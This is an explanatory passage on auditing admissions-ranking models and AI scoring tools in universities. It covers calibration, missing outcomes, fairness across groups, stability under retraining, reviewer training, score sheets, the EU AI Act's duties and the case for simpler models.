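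A model's accuracy also depends on the applicant pool. Lee and colleagues tested two models, which ranked the admitted applicant above the rejected one in 87 and 88 percent of pairs on regular-decision files, but in only 81 and 82 percent on the next year's early-decision files. An office should test a model on the kind of applicants the model will score.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Of 200 applicants with a predicted 30 percent chance of success, about 60 should succeed. A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. If it predicted twice everyone's true chance, for example, the order would stay the same, but an office that automatically gave a full reading to anyone above 30 percent would include people whose true chance was just over 15 percent.

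If the score is meant to predict success at university, the office can check its predictions only for the people it admitted, because rejected applicants never earn grades there. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 applicants and 200 places to show how misleading this check can be. The model predicts each applicant's chance of passing the first year, the office admits the top 200, and all of them enroll.

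| Applicants | Number | Predicted to pass | Would pass if enrolled | Can the office find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, upper half | 100 | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Admitted, lower half | 100 | 80 | 80 | Yes |
| Refused, from schools with few advanced courses | 100 | 40 | 90 | No |
| Refused, everyone else | 700 | 280 | 280 | No |

The model badly underrated 100 of the applicants whom the office refused, but it looks perfect when checked against only the admitted students. It predicted that 175 of them would pass, 175 did, and the upper half did better than the lower half. If the office had admitted the 100 underrated applicants instead of the lower half, 185 students would have passed. Retraining the model on the enrolled students' grades wouldn't help, because those grades contain no information about the applicants it underrated.

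Missing outcomes can also make a good ranking look bad. If everyone admitted has nearly the same score, the scores may hardly predict their grades, even though the ranking separated them well from the other 800 applicants.

An office can recover some of the missing information by finding out whether refused applicants graduated elsewhere, though other universities have different courses and standards. It could also set aside a few places for people with low scores. If it chose 20 people at random from all 800 refused applicants, about nine would pass when the model predicted eight, which is too small a difference to reveal anything. But a reviewer might suspect that the model underrates applicants from schools with few advanced courses. If the 20 places went to them, about 18 would pass, which would be almost impossible if the model were right. However, 20 other applicants would lose their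 places, so the office would need to be confident that it could defend the choice.

Denmark's admissions system routinely produces some of this evidence. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) explains that universities there rank applicants by their school grades, but applicants can also apply through a second quota, where people assess them. Students admitted that way have lower grades on average but are more likely to graduate. A ranking by grades alone would have put many of them too low. However, they chose the second route, so they may not be typical of everyone with similar grades. The study also has to assume that admitting different people wouldn't affect how many students switch courses.

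### Comparing groups

The simplest check compares each group's share of applicants with its share of the top of the ranking. A difference may reflect the groups' preparation rather than unfairness, and equal shares don't prove that the ranking is fair. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adopted holistic review in 2006 after protests about low minority enrollment. According to *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, underrepresented minorities' share of admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points, but the policy mostly changed who was admitted within each racial group. In every group, applicants with high test scores and less wealthy, less educated parents became less likely to be admitted, which a comparison of group shares would not have shown.

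An auditor should also check calibration within each group. For example, applicants with a certain test score might have a 70 percent chance of doing well if they belong to one group and 80 percent if they belong to another. A model that isn't given the group will predict about 75 percent for both (if the groups are equal in size), so it will rank the second group too low.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports that a model without race data misranked Black students in a nationally representative sample of American teenagers, because test scores and other school measures related differently to college success for them than for white students. In simulated admissions, including race in the model made it possible to admit more minority students without lowering average college grades.

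Results for small groups need particular care. If 8 of 20 applicants from one region make the top pool, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Combining several years of data or asking reviewers to read the 20 files may help.

### Removing race data from a ranking

Lee, Harvey and colleagues removed 12 features about race and ethnicity from their model to estimate how the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions would affect rankings. They counted Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants as underrepresented minorities, who made up 16 percent of all applicants and 51 percent of those the university had admitted.

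| Result | With race data | Without race data |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities in the top pool | 53% | 20% |
| Low-income applicants in the top pool | 31% | 26% |
| First-generation applicants in the top pool | 27% | 26% |
| People in the top pool whom the office had admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% |
| Average test-score percentile in the top pool | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| All applicants who were consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
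| All applicants who were consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| All applicants whose place varied | 31% | 42% |

Diversity falls substantially, while test scores rise by roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The researchers conclude that removing race data made the pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

The evidence about diversity is stronger than the evidence about merit. The study has no college grades and measures merit by the office's own decisions and by the test scores of applicants who chose to submit them. The average score was at the 97th percentile, which left little room for it to rise. The researchers acknowledge that training on past decisions treats those decisions as correct, although some rejected students may also have had merit. A supporter of the ruling could also point out that a group making up 16 percent of applicants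 made up 53 percent of the first model's top pool, which suggests race had carried a great deal of weight in the decisions the model learned from.

It is also unclear how much a change in the ranking would affect the admitted class. Lee, Harvey and colleagues assume that the order in which files are read matters because the class may be full before the office reaches the later ones. That is plausible, but the field experiment at the same university found little sign that the displayed decile affected decisions.

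### Stability under retraining

The last three rows of the table come from retraining the model 1,000 times, each time on a random sample of the same past applications. For each applicant, the researchers calculated self-consistency, which is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree on whether the applicant belongs in the top pool:

sc = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

M is the number of models, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top pool, and M₀ is the number that did not. If 975 of 1,000 models put an applicant in the pool, sc is 1 − (2 × 25 × 975) / (1,000 × 999), or about 0.95. If the models split evenly, sc is about 0.5.

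The researchers called a result consistent if sc was at least 0.95. The pool held 20 percent of applicants, but only 9 percent were consistently in it by that standard, so more than half of its places went to people whom some other version of the model would have left out. When the models had no race data, about three-quarters of the places went to such people. The threshold is strict, since an applicant's result counts as arbitrary even if 90 percent of the models put them in the pool. Still, the finding fits the field experiment, where two models gave 73.2 percent of applicants different deciles.

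A stable ranking can still be invalid. The program at St George's presumably deducted the same 15 points every time. But the amount of instability shows how far reviewers can rely on a small difference in rank. An office could average the results of many models, which usually makes a ranking steadier, or tell reviewers that an applicant made the top pool in 600 of 1,000 runs. That count would give reviewers a good reason not to treat the edge of the pool as a real boundary.

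### How reviewers used the ranking

A model can pass every other check and still do harm if staff use it for the wrong purpose. The log should show which score each reviewer saw, whether they saw it before or after making a recommendation, how long they spent on the file and whether they overrode the score. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on files in the top decile and three on those in the bottom, the office can't claim that everyone got the same reading. (A log can't show whether a reviewer was paying attention.)

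To find out what difference the score makes, an office could hide it on a random set of files until the reviewer has made a recommendation. If 5 percent of applicants get in, the office would need about 7,600 files with the score and 7,600 without to detect a change of one percentage point in that rate, by a common rule of thumb. A smaller office could compare reviewers' ratings instead of final decisions. About 400 files in each group would be enough to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in the average rating.

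Overrides are worth reading individually. Thirty overrides for applicants from one school might mean that a reviewer favours the school or that the software misreads its transcripts. The data team can find such a cluster, but it has to ask the reviewers for their reasons.

### What vendors and American law allow

A vendor that won't release its code or training files can prevent the office from retraining the model. Unless the contract forbids it, the office can still do much of the audit, because it has the applications, the scores and its own decisions. It can send the vendor copies of old files with one detail changed, or score the same files with each new version of the model and see which applicants move in the ranking. The vendor could also run the retraining test itself while an outside auditor checks the work in confidence. But access alone isn't enough, since St George's had both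 the program and its author on the premises and still used the program for years.

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling concerned the use of race in deciding whom to admit, which is different from comparing scores by race afterwards. Many American universities will still worry that such comparisons are now illegal. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which is mainly about businesses, argues that developers who examine racial effects when choosing between models aren't making any individual's outcome depend on race. It accepts that some remedies, such as training a model to equalise selection rates, may raise legal concerns.

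Federal policy has since become less favorable to that argument. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned institutions that receive federal money against using neutral criteria as stand-ins for race, and it might consider choosing a model for its racial effects an example of this. Yet in August 2025 President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more admissions data, and the department proposed that selective colleges report results by race and sex. No court appears to have decided whether a university may choose between admissions models as the 2024 paper recommends.

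Outsiders are analysing admissions by race too. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) compares decisions with grades, test scores, race and gender across more than 11,000 applications to Texas Tech's medical school from 2021 and 2022, before the ruling. It concludes that the school favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over academically similar white and Asian ones. Differences in letters or interviews could account for some of the gap, and a university that had done its own audit would be better able to say how much.

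The university would be prudent to keep race data away from reviewers and the model, and to have a separate team compare the results by race under legal advice. The university's response to the findings carries more legal risk than the comparison itself. If the team finds that software misreads transcripts from several mostly Black high schools, the university can fix the error for every school with the same transcript layout, without making any applicant's score depend on race.

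## Deciding what staff must know before a score is used

Once an office has checked its ranking, it can keep the score and train reviewers, replace it with a simpler rule, confine software to clerical work, or drop the score. The table shows the estimated cost of each option for a hypothetical office with 20,000 applications and 60 reviewers. A full reading takes 30 minutes, so using the score to select 8,000 files for a six-minute check instead saves 3,200 hours a year.

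| Option | Staff time saved in the first year | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score and train reviewers | About 3,000 hours, after two hours of training each and 80 hours of preparation | Little, if the score is sound and the training works |
| Use a simpler rule | About 3,000 hours, after 200 hours of building, testing and training | Some accuracy |
| Confine software to clerical work | About 1,000 hours, if it saves five minutes of typing per application and staff spend two minutes checking | The time saved on reading |
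| Drop the score | None | All the time saved, and a number that auditors could check |

Hours alone shouldn't settle the choice. If an audit finds that the ranking is unsound, training reviewers won't repair it.

### A one-page score sheet

If the office keeps the score, reviewers need a page they can open beside the applicant's file, with short answers to the seven questions. The sheet below is for an invented model that scores engineering applicants. It has six headings because "Inputs" covers both the features and the training data.

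| Heading | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The score predicts an applicant's average mark out of 100 in first-year engineering. It does not predict whether we would admit them or whether they would finish the degree. |
| Inputs | School marks out of 100, combined as 10 + 0.4 × mathematics + 0.2 × physics + 0.2 × the average of other subjects. We fitted the weights to the results of 1,900 students who started between 2021 and 2024. If there is no physics mark, the software uses 65. |
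| Omissions | Essays, letters, activities, illness, which courses the school offers and how strictly it marks. Consider these yourself. |
| Uncertainty | Half of the predictions were within 5 marks of the student's real average, and 90 percent were within 12. We could test only students who enrolled. Just 40 of them came from schools abroad, so treat scores for such applicants as rough guesses. |
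| Permitted uses | We use the score to decide which files get a full reading. In a full reading, record your recommendation before you open the score. Do not use it to choose between two applicants or to award scholarships. |
| Contact | Priya Nair, admissions data team, extension 4417. She can correct an input and rerun the score. A comment in the file will not change it. Version 3, September 2026. |

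The ban on choosing between two applicants follows from the uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7.4 marks. When one applicant's prediction is 4 marks higher than another's, and their errors are independent, the chance that she would really do better is:

Φ(4 / (7.4 × √2)) = Φ(0.38), or about 65 percent

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A reviewer who relied on that gap would pick the weaker student about a third of the time.

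Few vendors would let an office print the formula, and a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no formula that fits on a page. In either case, the sheet could instead list the features and show three or four old files with their scores. The other five headings don't require the formula.

### Ranking Facts

The best-known proposal for a label of this kind is Ranking Facts, a web tool that Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues presented in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018). It takes a table of data and a scoring formula and generates a label for the resulting ranking. They compared it to the label on packaged food, which gives shoppers information they could otherwise get only by setting up a chemistry lab. In their view, the vendor who produces a ranking should be responsible for explaining it.

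The "Recipe" part of the label lists the attributes in the formula and their weights. "Ingredients" lists the attributes most closely associated with a high rank, which may differ from those in the formula. When Yang and colleagues ranked computer science departments, the formula included average GRE scores, but these had no visible connection with rank, since the top ten departments had much the same scores as the rest.

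Suppose an admissions score gives grades a weight of 0.6 and the essay a weight of 0.4. Every serious applicant has between 9.0 and 9.2 for grades, while essay marks run from 3 to 9. Grades can then change a score by at most 0.12, and the essay by up to 2.4. A reviewer who knows only the weights would think that grades mattered most, although the essay accounts for nearly all the difference between these applicants' scores.

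Ranking Facts also measures stability, by fitting a line to the scores in rank order. A shallow slope means neighbours have nearly equal scores, so a small change in the data or the weights could reorder them. To assess fairness, the tool tests statistically whether a group does as well in the ranking as its share of the whole list would suggest, but it handles only two groups at a time. A diversity section compares the make-up of the top ten with that of the full list. In the example, all the top ten were large departments.

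This label describes the ranking, but an admissions office would need to add what the ranking is for, which uses the office permits and whom to ask about it. The paper demonstrates the tool but reports no test of whether people understood the labels.

Later work filled some of these gaps. In 2019 Stoyanovich and Bill Howe extended the idea to labels for datasets and models. The same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that state a model's intended uses and its results for different groups. Stoyanovich's group has since developed ShaRP, which uses Shapley values to explain an applicant's rank rather than their score. The two explanations can differ because an applicant can gain a full point without overtaking anyone.

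### Testing what reviewers understood

An office can test whether its sheet works by giving reviewers a file and its score, changing one thing in the file, and asking whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested language models' explanations in much the same way. The questions below use the engineering model.

| Change to the file | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
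|---|---|---|
| The mathematics mark drops from 80 to 70 | Falls by 4 | The reviewer doesn't know the main input |
| A new letter explains that the applicant was ill for a term | No change | The reviewer thinks the score allows for illness, so may make no allowance themselves |
| A much better essay replaces the original | No change | The reviewer takes the score for a judgment of the whole file |
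| A physics mark of 50 goes missing | Rises by 3 | The reviewer doesn't know how the software fills gaps |

With 12 questions and three possible answers to each, someone who guesses will get four right on average and has less than a 2 percent chance of getting eight or more, so eight is a reasonable pass mark. The office can get the correct answers by running the altered files through the model, so the test works even if nobody can write down the model's formula. If most reviewers miss the same question, the sheet is probably at fault.

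Reviewers who pass the test know how the score behaves, but they may still fail to use that knowledge on their fortieth file of the day. An office could check this by planting a few wrong scores among old files in a training session and counting how many reviewers notice. The results would be useful because there is little direct evidence on whether such training helps in admissions.

Training staff takes relatively little time. Virginia Tech has about 200 essay readers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Training each for two hours would take 400 hours, or 5 percent of the 8,000 hours the university expects its software to save.

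### What the AI Act will require

Some of this will become a legal duty for universities in the EU. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes those intended to determine admission to educational institutions, so it will normally cover a tool that scores applicants.

Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to provide instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and the information users need to interpret its output. A university could copy much of its score sheet from these instructions. A university that builds its own model, as the University of Texas did with GRADE, would generally have to write the instructions itself.

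Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a rather weak requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers should also be able to decide when not to use the system.

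Article 26 sets out the university's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the university must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system poses a risk to people's safety or rights. It must tell applicants that it uses the system, even if the system only assists the people who decide. If the university controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

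Article 26 doesn't clearly require training for every reviewer. A university could name one well-trained manager as the overseer and give 300 seasonal readers decile scores without explaining them. But if it relies on those readers to catch wrong scores, they are overseeing the system too, and it would be hard to argue that they don't need the training.

A general duty to support staff's understanding of AI won't fill that gap. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough. Results from a test like the one above would be much better evidence.

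The university must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for admissions. If an office scores an application in November and refuses it in March, it could delete the log in May. First-year marks for the students it admitted wouldn't exist until the following year, so nobody could compare the scores with them. Data protection law limits how long a university can keep personal data, but a planned audit is a good reason to keep the logs longer than the minimum.

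The AI Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. At a university with a January 2028 application deadline, they would therefore take effect partway through the application round, unless its system qualifies for the exemption for older systems.

### The American ethics guide

American colleges have much less guidance. The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) added AI to its *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* in August 2025, but only as one short item in 17 pages. Under it, members should "promote ethical practices" in using AI and make sure its use fits the association's values of transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity. A NACAC committee had asked for more, including specific guidelines on making AI in applicant review transparent to applicants.

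The guide is also voluntary. NACAC used to require members to follow its ethics code, but it replaced that requirement with recommendations in 2020, after the Justice Department objected to parts of the code on antitrust grounds.

Two older items in the guide may be more useful to a reviewer who wants answers: colleges should publish the factors they consider in admission decisions, and members should ensure that their vendors follow the profession's ethical practices. A score that affects decisions is a factor in them, so a college that follows the guide has good reason to disclose it. Student Defense (2026), an American advocacy group, has since published a list of dos and don'ts for evaluating applications with AI.

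### What a simpler rule gives up

An office may decide that a model is too complicated to explain and use a simpler one. The Danish study *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* gives the best available estimate of how much accuracy this loses. The researchers trained several models to predict whether a student would complete their degree programme. They used data on students who entered higher education between 2006 and 2016, then tested the models on the 2017 entrants. The main versions used only school grades and the programme the student entered.

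The models ranged in complexity from a logistic regression, the same general type as GRADE, to a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models. The transformer processed each student's grades as a sequence of events.

The researchers also simulated the 10 percent cut in places that the Danish government had recently ordered. For each method, they rejected the tenth of admitted students in every programme who ranked lowest. Since these students had actually enrolled, the records show how many of them finished. Lower figures in the last two columns are better because they mean fewer of the rejected students would have finished.

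| Method | Chance of ranking a student who finished above one who didn't | Finished, among 3,470 refused from those admitted on grades | Finished, among 555 refused from those admitted by human assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ranking | 64.6% (grade average and programme) | 55.4% | 64.5% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Boosted trees | 68.5% | 45.2% | 57.7% |
| Transformer | 69.6% | 42.2% | 54.8% |

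Across both routes, the existing rankings would have refused 2,281 people who went on to finish, the logistic regression 1,904 and the transformer 1,768. For every 100 refusals, the logistic regression would turn away about three more future graduates than the transformer, and the existing rankings about 13 more. Switching from the existing rankings to the logistic regression would achieve most of this reduction. The researchers think a logistic regression could comply with the AI Act, but doubt whether a transformer can, because nobody fully understands what drives its predictions.

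That makes a strong case for the simpler model, though it was still fairly complex. The Danish logistic regression used an average grade for each course and further summaries for groups of subjects, so a reviewer could look up any weight but couldn't work out a score on paper. The only rule simple enough to work out that way was the existing grade average, and it did worse. Lee, Harvey and colleagues tested a short rule at an American university that sorted applicants by mathematics level and test scores, and it also did worse than a model.

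The comparison with human assessors is less reliable. Their rankings predicted completion less well than the models' did, even though the assessors saw essays and CVs that the models did not have. But applicants chose to be assessed this way, and the assessors may have been looking for qualities other than the ability to finish. The study also can't show how any method would have ranked applicants the universities rejected.

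The models and the existing rankings were about equally accurate across sex, immigrant background and social class. But the models' error rates differed between groups, mostly to the disadvantage of groups that already face disadvantages, and also of men. The researchers couldn't calculate error rates for the existing rankings, so nobody knows whether the models or the rankings had worse disparities.

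They estimated that even the logistic regression would raise government revenue by $86 million a year, against annual running costs of $16.6 million. Of those costs, $15.6 million was the expected loss from people overriding good predictions. They took the override rate of 18 percent from research on bail judges, without observing any overrides themselves, and assumed that a person who overrides the model does no better than the existing ranking. Admissions reviewers who read the letters might do considerably better than the existing ranking.

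According to the study, overrides are also harder to judge in admissions than in many other settings because each one affects other applicants. If a reviewer moves an applicant from 131st to 90th, 41 people drop one place, and on a course with 100 places one of them loses an offer.

### Confining software to clerical work

Offices that use software only to read transcripts or check that files are complete avoid most of the problems with explaining a score, because staff can compare the output with the document. In the EU, such a tool may also fall outside the high-risk rules, because Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts narrow procedural tasks unless the system profiles people. The Danish researchers' statement that admissions systems would automatically be high-risk is therefore slightly too broad.

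Deciding which tasks count as clerical is difficult. Lowry, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI and Admissions*, describes software that checks transcripts against a minimum grade average and looks for "red flags" in recommendations. Anyone can verify the grade check in a minute, but flagging a recommendation requires a judgment about what makes a letter worrying. A reviewer who sees only the flag knows as little as one who sees only a decile.

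Fraud detection is another borderline case. The Los Angeles Times reports that Golden West College in California used to spend 20 to 30 hours a week looking for fake applicants by hand, and now uses software to flag them. As a final check, teaching staff report students who never respond or turn up, which catches fakes the software missed. But if the software wrongly flagged a real applicant and the college blocked the application, this check would not reveal the mistake, because that person would never be on a class list.

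Even an obviously clerical tool needs a short instruction sheet. In the earlier example, a misread chemistry mark lowered an applicant's score by three deciles. The reviewer could have caught the error with a one-line instruction to compare the marks with the transcript.

### Dropping a score that everyone understands

Duke University's decision to stop rating essays shows that a score can become useless without being opaque. According to the Duke Chronicle's *University streamlines admissions* (2012), human readers rated each applicant from one to five in six categories, including essays. By 2023 the categories were curriculum, academics, recommendations, essays, activities and test scores, and the office added the ratings to get a total out of 30.

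Duke then dropped the ratings for essays and test scores and kept the other four. The dean of admissions, Christoph Guttentag, told The Duke Chronicle that the office no longer assumed an essay accurately reflected a student's own writing ability. He said readers would use essays to understand the applicant, and that content and insight would matter more than style. His explanation does not cover the test-score rating.

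More training would not have saved the essay rating. The readers knew exactly what it was meant to measure, but the essays were no longer good evidence of it. UNC later gave a similar reason for withdrawing its automated essay scores.

An office loses something useful when it drops a numerical rating, even for good reasons. Guttentag acknowledged that numerical ratings had been valuable for identifying competitive applicants. The essay rating ran from one to five, so it could change an applicant's total by at most four points. An unrated essay might count for less than that or for much more, and the file contains no number an auditor could use to find out which. An office that drops a rating should ask readers to write a sentence on what the essay added, so that someone can later check whether readers treated similar essays alike.

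### The objection that people are opaque too

Some defenders of scoring software would say that all this concern is one-sided, because reviewers can't fully explain their own judgments either. The argument rests on three claims that can't all be true:

1. A university shouldn't rely on a judgment that nobody can fully explain.
2. Nobody can fully explain a reviewer's judgment, including the reviewer.
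3. Universities may rely on reviewers' judgments.

Anyone who accepts the second and third has to give up the first, and the first was the reason for distrusting opaque scores.

The second claim is largely right. Lowry argues that people can state the features they look for, such as a cat's whiskers and pointed ears, while nobody knows which features software uses. But people can list good reasons for a judgment without knowing which ones affected it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position when asked why. A reviewer who prefers the first good essay after ten dull ones may be just as unaware that the order affected their judgment.

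Reviewers also disagree with each other. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 essays by college freshmen into nine grades. About a third of the essays received all nine grades, and every essay received at least five. The readers had no shared criteria, so trained reviewers with a rubric should agree much more closely. Still, if an applicant has the bad luck to get a harsh reader, no explanation of the decision will reveal it.

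The third claim is true only with qualifications. Universities take precautions against unreliable reviewers. UCLA has two specially trained people evaluate each applicant, for example, and other offices use committees.

The first claim is too strong as it stands, because a rule against every judgment that nobody can fully explain would leave a university unable to admit anyone. Reviewers can reasonably ask for less than a full explanation, but they need to know what a judgment is about, what went into it and how often it is wrong. When the judgment is a colleague's essay mark, they usually know the first two, because they had the same training and can read the same essay. With a vendor's score, they may know none of the three, even though the vendor could tell them.

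One difference between a faulty reader and a faulty model is scale. Each UCLA reader sees less than 1 percent of the pool, and someone else also evaluates those applicants. A model with the same fault would affect every applicant.

Applicants also find it harder to escape errors that every university makes. Suppose a good applicant applies to five universities, and each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly refusing her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If all five follow the same model's score, they make the same error together, and the chance is 30 percent. Real reviewers' errors aren't fully independent, since many share the same prejudices, as the assessors at St George's did, so the true difference is smaller, but probably still large.

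If a colleague asks a reviewer whether they saw the letter about an applicant's illness, the reviewer may reopen the file and change the recommendation. The reviewer's account of their original reasons may be wrong, but they can consider the new fact, and they have to defend the result. A fixed scoring model that never receives letters can't take this one into account, however well someone explains the score.

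An auditor can test scoring software by changing one word in an essay and scoring it again, and can repeat this a thousand times. That is impossible with a human reader, who remembers the first version. A fault in the software's model can also be corrected in one place, while 300 readers with the same bad habit would all need retraining.

In other respects, people and software need the same checks. Both can give reasons that had no effect on the mark and repeat the prejudices of earlier committees. An office that demands an error rate from its vendor should also have a second person re-mark a random sample of its reviewers' files without seeing the first mark, because it probably doesn't know its reviewers' error rate either.
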